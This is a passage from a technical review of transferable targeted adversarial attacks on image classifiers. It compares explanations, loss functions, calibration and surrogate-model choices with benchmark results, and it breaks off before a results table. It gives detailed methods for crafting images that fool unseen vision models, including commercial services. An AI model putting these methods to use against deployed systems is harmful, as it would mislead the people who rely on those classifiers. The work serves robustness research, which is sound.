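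The main weakness of the overfitting explanation is that it applies to untargeted attacks as well. To explain why targeted attacks transfer worse, it needs a further premise, for instance that a partly overfitted perturbation can still push the victim model's prediction out of the true class but not into a chosen one. Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives some reason to doubt that overfitting is the main cause. The untargeted OPS attack fooled VGG-16 almost every time, so it can't have overfitted badly to ResNet-50, yet its targeted form succeeded on only about a fifth of images. But OPS's settings may suit untargeted attacks better, since the L2T attack lost far less of its success when targeted.

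Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks keep improving well beyond 20 steps. This is another difficulty for the view that fitting the surrogate more closely hurts transfer, since long attacks should then do worse than short ones. The random resizing in those attacks may explain the result. It changes the task at every step, so extra steps may not fit the surrogate more closely. That seems plausible to a point, but it means that step counts alone can't show whether closer fitting hurts transfer.

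If overfitting is the cause, the remedies should resemble those for an overfitted model. Targeted attacks should transfer better with random image transformations, several surrogates, a smoother surrogate, or disturbances to the surrogate's intermediate layers. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), for example, mixes in features from other images, so the attack has to produce the target class despite competing features.

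### Non-robust features

The overfitting argument treats much of a perturbation as an accident of one model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations often contain real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people can't see. They use "feature" more broadly than for the values in a network's intermediate layers, to mean any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

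$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful under the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may apply:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Networks learn these features along with robust ones because training favors any feature that predicts the label.

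To test this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on each CIFAR-10 training picture, with a randomly chosen target class, and relabelled the picture with that target. About nine in ten of the new labels look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The same experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes gave 87.9%. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with the new labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

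In a harder version, all pictures of any given class had the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class. The network still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked this result to transfer. They trained five architectures on the harder set, which they had built with a ResNet-50. Adversarial images from the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. The same was true of targeted attacks when the researchers counted only images that produced the target class. This is some of the most direct evidence on targeted transfer, though it comes from only five architectures. It suggests that a targeted image transfers to the extent that the victim has learned the same non-robust features as the surrogate.

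Waseda and colleagues add to the feature explanation that models give the same features different weight. Without this difference, a perturbation that contains evidence for "airplane" should make other models that use this evidence also predict "airplane", and targeted attacks would transfer more often than they do. Suppose an attack adds some dog features and some frog features to a picture of a cat. A model that relies more on the dog features classifies the picture as a dog, while one that relies more on the frog features classifies it as a frog. Both errors count as untargeted successes, but at most one is the target class. They report that images that caused different mistakes can contain non-robust features of both wrong classes.

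Some adversarial perturbations exploit something other than useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify well. Such perturbations may overfit to the network used to create them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using training with labels and three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Adversarial images also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and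 colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. For targeted transfer, this limits the theory more than it refutes it, because the usual surrogates and victims all learned from labelled ImageNet pictures.

It is less clear when two such models will learn the same features. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports that targeted images transferred better between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 than to VGG-19, and attributes this to the shortcut connections that the first two share. The results of Zeng and colleagues complicate that explanation. Their Logit attack, using ResNet-50 as the source, reached the target class on 70.0% of images against DenseNet-121, but also on 61.9% against VGG-16, which has no such connections, and on only 9.1% against Inception-v3.

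The feature explanation predicts that perturbations that transfer well will look more like the target class. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that stronger transferable examples have sometimes looked more meaningful to people. Targeted attacks should therefore transfer better when the surrogate's features are widely shared, or when the attack pushes the image's intermediate features toward those of the target class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones, which would favour slightly robust surrogates.

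### Attention mismatch

Two models might use similar patterns but respond to them in different parts of the image. Zeng and colleagues argue that models rely on overlapping regions to recognise the true class, but on very different regions for the target class. An untargeted attack that disrupts the surrogate's region for the true class therefore also disrupts the victim's. A targeted attack may add evidence for the target class in places where the victim hardly responds to it.

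They illustrate this with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score. They used VGG-16 to craft an attack on a picture with "marmoset" as the target. VGG-16's map for "marmoset" centred on the lower part of a crown of flowers, while ResNet-50's centred on the lower right of the picture. The attack failed on ResNet-50 and the two other victim models they tried.

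To measure the mismatch over 200 pictures, they kept only the strongest areas of each map and calculated

$$C = \frac{|A_v \cap A_s|}{|A_v|}$$

where $A_v$ is the victim's area for the target class and $A_s$ is the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average was 0.38 for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 0.25 for Inception-v3. Their own method, which attacks separate blocks of the picture as well as the whole, raised these averages to between 0.50 and 0.65, and targeted success rose too. On ResNet-50 it went from 0.3% to 16.4%.

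However, $C$ would equal 1 if the surrogate's area covered the whole image, so an attack that spreads target evidence widely raises $C$ even if the victim's map stays the same. The mismatch may also be a result of the failed attack rather than its cause, because the victim's map for the target class may be mostly noise when the victim gives that class a low score. A fairer test would measure the overlap for the true class in the same way, and check whether images with more overlap transfer more often under a single attack.

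If attention mismatch is the cause, spreading evidence for the target class across many parts of the image should improve transfer much more than strengthening it in one place.

### Which observations separate the explanations

Using several surrogates should help under every explanation. It restricts the search to shared target regions, reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, favours features that more than one model uses, and probably covers more of the parts of the image that a victim model relies on. Random transformations fit almost as many explanations. Zeng and colleagues' blocks, for example, may spread target evidence across the image, but they also vary the surrogate's input at every step, which could reduce overfitting. A method's success is therefore weak evidence for the explanation its inventors give.

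The label a victim gives after a failed attack is more informative. A perturbation made up entirely of the surrogate's quirks would affect the victim about as much as random noise. Yet Liu and colleagues' targeted images from VGG-16 misled the Clarifai service much more often than noise of similar size misled their own five networks. The comparison is rough because the victims differ, but much of the perturbation seems to have transferred even though the target label did not. This would be expected if models weight features differently or arrange the wrong classes differently.

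Katzir and Elovici trained copies of VGG-19 on the same pictures, and the copies often didn't make the same mistakes. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which features a model learns, and chance in training must matter too. This fits both overfitting and the idea that models weight features differently.

A network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures can recognise ordinary ones, and this result is the best test of the explanations. The feature explanation predicts it, but overfitting alone gives no reason to expect it, and neither does a mismatch in attention. The geometric explanation is compatible with the result but doesn't predict it, because it describes where the class regions lie but not why they lie there. Shared features could explain why two models' target regions overlap at all, and differences in how the models weight those features could explain why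 the overlap is small.

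## Loss functions on the classifier's output

Each step of an iterative attack follows the gradient of a loss that the attacker chooses. Early targeted attacks used cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Replacing it with the target class's raw logit and running the attack for longer raised the targeted success rate between some pairs of networks from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. The usual explanation is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks during the attack, but this is probably incomplete, because the standard attack discards the gradient's size.

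### How the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks

Written in terms of the logits, cross-entropy for the target class $t$ is

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to the target logit is −1. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which equals $p_t$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit $z_t$ is close to −1 when the surrogate gives the target class little probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. Suppose one rival class has a logit of 5 and the other 998 have logits of 0. The gradient is about −0.05 when the target logit is 10 and about −0.0004 when it is 15. The logit loss, $L = -z_t$, has a gradient of −1 in both cases.

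Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, blamed this decline for much of the poor transfer of targeted attacks, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that it stops an attack from improving. But I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so if every entry becomes 100 times smaller, every colour value still moves as far as before, unless the computer rounds the smallest entries to zero. Standard momentum doesn't change this, because it first divides each gradient by its overall size.

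The direction of the gradient is a different matter. The derivative of $J$ with respect to a rival's logit $z_j$ is $p_j$, so an attack that lowers $J$ also pushes the rivals down. Taking out the common factor gives

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

The gradient fades because of the factor $1-p_t$, which normalisation removes. The bracketed term raises the target logit and lowers a weighted average of the rivals' logits. The weights $q_j$ add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the rivals' logits. In the example, the strongest rival gets 13% of the weight whether the target logit is 10 or 15. If that rival's logit were 10, it would get 96%. Cross-entropy can therefore put almost as much weight on lowering a single rival's logit as on raising the target's, while the logit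 loss only raises the target's.

### Whether the attacks normalise

The published momentum formulas differ on this point. Zhao and colleagues include the division. Li and colleagues' algorithm adds up the raw gradients, as does the formula in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels* by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues.

Without the division, gradient size matters even though the final step uses only signs, because large early gradients outweigh small later ones in the total. For example, with a decay factor of 1, if a colour value's first gradient is +1 and all later ones are −0.05, the total doesn't turn negative until the 21st small gradient. If all the gradients had the same size, it would turn negative at the second negative gradient. The code that produced the results may also differ from the printed formula, so the formulas alone can't show whether fading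 gradients hurt these attacks.

### Po+Trip

Li and colleagues were trying to prevent what they call "noise curing", in which successive perturbations become too similar for the attack to correct its course. They acknowledge that standard momentum rescales the gradients, but object that this gives a weak gradient as much weight as a strong one. In their test on ten images, successive perturbations were still very similar in the last steps of an attack that rescaled its gradients, so shrinking gradients can't be the cause there. With a decay factor of 1, each new gradient is a smaller share of a growing total, so some of this similarity would appear under any loss.

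Their replacement for cross-entropy, Po+Trip, has two parts. The first is the Poincaré distance, which comes from a geometry inside a ball of radius 1 where distances grow without limit near the surface:

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The point $v$ represents the target class, with a 1 for that class and 0 for all others, minus a constant of 0.0001. Without the constant, $v$ would lie on the surface of the unit ball, infinitely far from every other point. The gradient of the Poincaré distance grows as $u$ nears the surface. Over 20 steps, this gradient grew slightly, while that of cross-entropy shrank.

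The second part is a triplet loss, which compares the logits' distance from the target class with their distance from the true class $o$. With the angular distance that Li and colleagues chose, it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|z_o| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right)$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.007 and gave the term a weight of 0.01. Because $\gamma$ is so small, the term falls to zero soon after the target's logit exceeds that of the true class. The term is meant to keep the victim model from predicting the true label, which happened more often with the Poincaré distance alone.

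The main test used adversarial images built on five networks to attack a sixth. With random resizing and padding, cross-entropy had an average targeted success rate of 29.1%. The Poincaré distance raised it to 35.9%, and the triplet loss to 38.0%. Against adversarially trained networks, blurring the gradient improved success more than changing the loss did. On one adversarially trained Inception-v3, the Poincaré distance and triplet loss together (Po+Trip) succeeded on 1.2% of images without blurring, cross-entropy with blurring on 13.7%, and Po+Trip with blurring on 18.1%. All of these attacks stopped after 20 steps.

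### The logit loss and longer attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss over 300 steps. All three attacks used momentum, gradient blurring, and random resizing and padding, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
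| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
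| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the three losses have success rates within 3 percentage points of each other after 20 steps. After 300 steps, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points. Most researchers had previously stopped at 20 steps, where the results would have suggested that the choice of loss hardly matters. The full 300-step run takes only about three seconds per image.

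Short runs can reverse the ranking of two losses. With several surrogates, some of them similar in design to the victim, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6% on average) but lost to it after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%). The logit loss reached 88.1%, but this test is too easy to separate the losses, so Zhao and colleagues added one in which no surrogate resembled the victim. The logit loss was clearly ahead in that test. In a similar test with 200 steps, Zeng and colleagues found that the logit loss averaged 65.0%, cross-entropy 58.0% and Po+Trip 50.6%.

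Zhao and colleagues suggest that Po+Trip does badly because its growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. This seems inconsistent with the algorithm, since the sign function fixes how far each value moves in a step. They also found that changing the step size made little difference.

Two of their other results suggest that the gradient's direction matters. One concerns the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) loss, which raises the target's logit and lowers the highest logit among the other classes. Without its optional confidence limit, its gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink during the attack. The loss still transferred much worse than the logit loss, and early in the run it was even worse than cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lowering other classes' logits interferes with raising the target's.

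The second result comes from a test that started from random noise, with no perturbation budget and no momentum. If the rest of the loop was the same, each step used only the signs of the current gradient, so the gradient's size could not matter. From ResNet-50, the logit loss succeeded 84.1% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 74.2% on VGG-16, against 69.3% and 54.1% for cross-entropy. The gradient's direction alone therefore seems to account for 15 to 20 points in this setting. The gap was 30 to 32 points in the ordinary tests, so the fading gradient may also contribute, although the tests differ in more than momentum. Po+Trip did better in this test than in the ordinary ones, with 88.1% on DenseNet-121 and 67.8% on VGG-16.

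The unlimited perturbations partly resembled the target class. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that targeted transfer depends on robust features that many models learn and people also recognise. They then used the logit loss on a plain grey image to make one perturbation per class, and added each one to all 1,000 pictures. On VGG-16, these perturbations produced the intended class 65.9% of the time, against 20.1% for those made with cross-entropy. On ResNet-50, the rates were 22.8% and 9.2%.

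The logit loss was also competitive with TTP, which trains a separate generator network for each target class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP was slightly ahead on DenseNet-121, at 79.6% to 75.9%. With four ResNets, the logit loss led 99.4% to 92.9%, and with the budget halved to 8/255, it led 92.6% to 63.2%. It was also the best of the three losses on a commercial image-labelling service and against low-ranked targets. However, its absolute success rates depend heavily on the setup. The 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 is nearly three times its rate in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

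### Calibrating the logits

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) re-examined cross-entropy by tracking the logits of 50 adversarial images during the attack. With cross-entropy, the margin between the target's logit and those of competing classes grew quickly, then levelled off, after which the highest logits all fell together. With the logit loss, the margin kept growing, although the competing classes' logits rose too.

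The plateau is some evidence for the fading-gradient explanation. The bracket in the formula for $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the target's lead over a smoothed maximum of its rivals, so an attack that followed it at full strength should keep widening that lead for as long as the budget allowed. A running total of raw gradients would produce such a plateau because late gradients add little to the total. But the attack may also have been unable to widen the lead further.

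Their first remedy is to divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature $\tau$, before computing cross-entropy. This delays the fading and spreads the push against rivals more evenly. In the earlier example, a rival with a logit of 10 gets 96% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 5. At very high temperatures, all rivals get nearly the same weight. Weng and colleagues show that these equal pushes almost cancel, because the last layer's weights for all classes add up to roughly zero. This leaves the push on the target, so cross-entropy at a high temperature pushes in nearly the same direction as the logit loss.

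The second remedy divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest. Once the target leads, its scaled logit is always 1 above the next largest, which keeps its probability below 73%. The third remedy replaces cross-entropy with the cosine of the angle between the image's final features and the last layer's weights for the target class. Targeted success rates are again in per cent after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

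| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 0.5$ | 13.2 / 16.0 / 19.5 | 4.2 / 5.0 / 6.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 1$ (standard) | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7 | 12.3 / 17.2 / 18.4 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 2$ | 34.2 / 62.8 / 67.7 | 18.7 / 35.0 / 36.1 | 1.8 / 1.9 / 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 5$ | 33.3 / 69.9 / 77.8 | 19.3 / 43.4 / 47.5 | 3.3 / 7.6 / 7.8 |
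| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 10$ | 31.6 / 68.5 / 77.0 | 17.9 / 43.2 / 49.3 | 3.4 / 10.5 / 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 50$ | 30.2 / 64.7 / 72.7 | 17.3 / 39.6 / 44.8 | 3.9 / 12.0 / 14.5 |
| Logit | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8 | 17.4 / 38.6 / 43.5 | 3.5 / 12.0 / 13.9 |
| Margin | 33.3 / 65.8 / 76.5 | 18.8 / 42.8 / 47.2 | 3.5 / 12.5 / 14.5 |
| Angle | 38.9 / 72.5 / 77.2 | 20.6 / 43.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.5 |

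The results at high temperatures show that a small gradient does no harm by itself. At a temperature of 100, the gradient with respect to the target logit cannot exceed 0.01 in size, yet the attack from ResNet-50 succeeded on 72.3% of images against DenseNet-121, almost the same as with the logit loss. A decline in the gradient during the run could still matter if the program added up raw gradients, and a higher temperature also prevents that decline. Running each loss with and without the division would separate the two effects.

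From ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, temperatures of 5 to 10 do somewhat better than the logit loss, so mildly penalizing the highest-scoring other classes seems to help. From VGG-16, the best temperature is higher. The margin version doesn't require choosing a temperature. The angle version does well from two surrogates but fails almost completely from VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues do not explain why. Combining the angle version with a temperature of 5 gave their best result from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 82.4%, but only 2.3% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121.

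Dividing the logits by a temperature also helps attacks that train a generator. For a generator trained on ImageNet images against ResNet-50, a temperature of 5 raised the average success rate on four victim models from about 76% to 90%.

Because the best calibration varied between surrogates, Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, proposed a divisor that adapts to each image:

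$$C = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\sigma \tau}$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits, and $\tau$ is 2. They had first tried dividing by $\sigma\tau$ alone, but $\sigma$ grows as the target's logit rises, and the scaled logits became too even.

The improvement over the older calibrations is small. Averaged over 16 models, including the surrogate itself, the normalised loss scored 37.8% from ResNet-50, against 37.3% for the best older calibration and 34.8% for the logit loss. From Inception-v3, it was no better than the others. Adding it to other attacks, including one that mixes in stored features, usually gained 1 to 5 points over the logit loss, except from Inception-v3, where the gains were under 1 point. It slightly hurt an attack that uses dimmed copies of the picture. (The paper's other proposal, truncated feature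 mixing, changes the surrogate's layers rather than the loss.)

### Pushing down selected classes

The logit loss does not directly lower the logit of any other class. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) points out that the true class's logit may even rise during the attack, and proposes a balanced logit loss that accounts for both the true and target classes' logits. Zeng and colleagues give an example of an attack that failed to transfer. They attacked a picture of a bulbul, a songbird, with "church" as the target. Confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to 0.0 on ResNet-50, the surrogate, but was still 0.87 on Inception-v3.

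Their loss therefore subtracts a fraction of the true class's logit:

$$L = -(z_t - 0.2\, z_o)$$

The triplet loss in Po+Trip resembles the new loss, but its angular distance is greatest when the true class's logit is zero, so only the new loss keeps pushing that logit below zero. For the last quarter of the run, Zeng and colleagues also suppress the ten other labels that the surrogate scores highest. These labels often resemble the target, so suppressing them could weaken the evidence for the target too. If the target is "bulbul", for instance, they may include other birds such as "jay" and "jacamar". Zeng and colleagues therefore use only the part of the suppression gradient that is perpendicular to the main gradient.

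After 200 steps, this raised the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 70.0% with the logit loss to 74.9%, and from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 from 42.6% to 48.1%. It changed little when VGG-16 or Inception-v3 was the source model. These gains are compatible with the poor results of cross-entropy and C&W. Those losses suppress the strongest competing class most, and late in an attack that is often a class similar to the target. This loss instead gives the true class a small, fixed weight and protects the target from the other classes. The difference could explain why some suppression helps and some hurts, though Zeng and colleagues report no test of the two together.

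### What a better loss can't repair

The gradient of any loss on the output is a weighted sum of the surrogate's logit gradients, $\sum_j c_j \nabla_x z_j$, and the choice of loss determines the weights $c_j$. A better loss can keep the attack improving for hundreds of steps and stop it from focusing on the wrong competing classes, but it can't add patterns to which the surrogate doesn't respond.

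The results from weak surrogates fit this limit. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, all seven losses that Weng and colleagues compared directly had success rates below 4% on every victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success rose from 53.4% to as much as 57.2% when they combined the logit loss or their own calibrated losses with an attack that renders the image onto 3D objects. However, two adversarially trained victims never classified more than 1.7% of images as the target class.

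The logit loss can also outweigh other terms in the objective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a part of it. This term helped less when combined with the logit loss, probably because the logit loss can grow without limit while the similarity score can't.

Changing the surrogate can matter far more than changing the loss. In the 2024 tests by Weng and colleagues, replacing the standard ResNet-50 with one trained against very small perturbations raised the logit loss's average success rate on 14 other networks from about 30% to 50%.

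## Choosing or retraining the surrogate model

With the same attack and victim, the choice of surrogate can change the targeted success rate more than tenfold. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024) used four ordinary networks as surrogates for the same attack, which combined the logit loss, momentum, gradient blurring and random resizing over 100 steps. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, with the rate on the surrogate itself in brackets.

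| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | (98.7) | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.0 | 39.3 | (98.8) | 33.6 |
| VGG-16 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 12.2 | (95.4) |
| Inception-v3 | (99.0) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

An attack's success rate on the surrogate doesn't predict how well it transfers, since Inception-v3 has the highest rate on itself and the lowest rates on other networks. After Wu and colleagues retrained Inception-v3 by a method described below, the same attack succeeded on 44% to 58% of images against the other three networks. Retraining changed only the weights, so the architecture can't be the main reason for the original poor transfer.

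Most methods in this section try to produce either one surrogate that responds to patterns other models also use, or many slightly different surrogates.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept a standard attack and changed only the surrogate. They used ResNet-50s that had gone through adversarial training, which solves

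$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner step finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on a training picture, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network still classifies the perturbed picture correctly. The robustness parameter $r$ limits the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ordinary training is the case $r = 0$, and Springer and colleagues tested nine other values, from 0.01 to 5.

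The best values are tiny. If a perturbation of length 0.1 changed all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224-pixel image equally, each value would change by less than a tenth of a level on the 0–255 scale. By comparison, the attack may change each value by 16 levels.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class and with a random target, and ran each attack for 300 steps. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for $r = 0$, 0.1 and 1. CLIP is trained to match images with captions rather than to assign ImageNet labels.

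| Victim | Logit loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 / 78.8 / 62.4 | 9.6 / 59.4 / 69.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 / 73.1 / 55.0 | 10.6 / 50.8 / 58.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 / 84.0 / 67.0 | 40.5 / 78.8 / 69.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (CNN) | 39.6 / 68.9 / 53.6 | 6.8 / 41.1 / 56.9 |
| ViT | 3.9 / 33.4 / 36.0 | 0.8 / 8.6 / 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 / 11.2 / 26.7 | 0.1 / 2.4 / 19.9 |

With the logit loss, success on every CNN peaked at about $r = 0.1$. Attacks on transformers needed a more robust surrogate, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to compromise on $r$. The best loss also depends on how robust the surrogate is. At $r = 1$, cross-entropy beats the logit loss on seven of the eight CNNs tested, although it is far behind at $r = 0$.

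Springer and colleagues also attacked five CNNs trained to resist perturbations of length up to 3. Adversarial images made with an ordinary surrogate didn't transfer to them, but the attacks succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate became more robust. An appendix to *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* reports smaller gains on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while two ordinary networks may share few. To test this, they altered an image until the surrogate's features in the layer just before the logits nearly matched those of a second image. They then checked whether the victim's features for the two images also matched, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

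Across 9,900 pairs of images, the average similarity in VGG-16 was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 at $r = 0.1$ and 0.33 again at $r = 5$. In ViT, it rose from 0.07 to about 0.21, then fell to 0.09. The similarity peaked at roughly the same values of $r$ as targeted success did.

This supports the idea of shared features, but adversarial training may also smooth the surrogate's loss, which could make any attack on it transfer better, whether the attack targets a label or a set of features. The absolute similarities are also hard to interpret on their own. The similarity for CLIP is 0.53 even with an ordinary surrogate, from which almost no targeted attacks transfer to CLIP, so unrelated pictures probably have fairly similar CLIP features to begin with.

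### Why too much robustness hurts

Springer and colleagues hypothesize that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on. An attack on the robust network would then leave those features unchanged, and an ordinary victim would continue to respond to them. The fall in feature similarity at high $r$ is consistent with this hypothesis.

A simpler possible explanation is that a very robust surrogate is hard to fool, so the attack runs out of budget before it builds strong evidence for the target. But a weaker attack should also do worse on defended victims, whereas success on them rose with the surrogate's robustness. The hypothesis predicts this difference between defended and undefended victims, because defended victims don't rely on fragile features either. Both effects could still contribute, and measuring the surrogate's confidence in the target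 class at each value of $r$ would help to separate them.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack builds one image on several surrogates. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, list three quantities that the attacker can average: the losses, the predicted probabilities or the logits. For $K$ surrogates and cross-entropy, the three objectives are

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_t^{(k)}$$

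$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_t^{(k)}\right)$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log \operatorname{softmax}_t\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k z^{(k)}\right)$$

where $p_t^{(k)}$ is the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the target class and $z^{(k)}$ is its list of logits.

Suppose one surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. Averaging the probabilities makes the gradient on the first surrogate's target logit about 90 times larger than on the second's, although the attack has already fooled the first model. Averaging the losses makes the second's gradient ten times larger than the first's, and averaging the logits makes the two equal.

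This matters for targeted attacks because a distant target class starts with a probability near zero on every surrogate, and the attack may succeed on one surrogate long before the others. Averaging the probabilities then leaves little gradient for improving the attack on the rest. With the logit loss, averaging the losses is equivalent to averaging the logits, though a surrogate whose logits change steeply can still dominate.

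Adding ordinary surrogates doesn't always help much. Wu and colleagues used cross-entropy to attack six at once, three Inception networks and three ResNets. The targeted success rate was 3.1% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and at most 0.1% on three adversarially trained networks. In tests by Springer and colleagues, attacks on a single robust ResNet-50 with the same loss reached 29.9% on a ViT. The comparison is rough because those attacks ran for 300 steps rather than 100, but it suggests that the kind of surrogate can matter more than the number.

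In tests by Su and colleagues, using an ensemble of surrogates helped CFM more than RaPA, a stronger attack that they developed. The surrogates were five CNNs, and the victims were six transformer-based models, including CLIP. CFM's average success rate rose from 32.2% with ResNet-50 alone to 60.7% with all five CNNs. RaPA's rose from 45.0% to 63.3%, so its lead shrank from about 13 points to under 3. Su and colleagues also note that suitable models for the same task can be hard to find, which is one reason to make many surrogates from a single model.

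### Sharpness-aware self-distillation

Wu and colleagues retrain the surrogate to make its loss flatter. A flat loss changes little when the weights change slightly, and they expect such a network to rely more on general features and less on its own quirks. Their method, SASD-WS, has three steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on ImageNet. At each update, find the small change in weights that most raises the loss, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights.
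2. Train the surrogate to imitate the copy's output probabilities, again using the gradient at the worst nearby weights. This is the self-distillation, and it takes less than one pass through the training set.
3. Multiply the weights of the convolutional layers by 0.93.

The third step, weight scaling, stands in for an ensemble of networks in which a random 7% of those weights are zero. On average, random pruning leaves each weight at 93% of its value. If the pruned networks differ only slightly from their average, a first-order approximation gives

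$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\omega_i) \approx f(\bar{\omega}), \qquad \bar{\omega} = 0.93\,\omega$$

because the individual deviations from $\bar{\omega}$ cancel. The attacker therefore runs one network instead of many.

The separate results show that both parts help. These are targeted success rates in per cent from ResNet-50.

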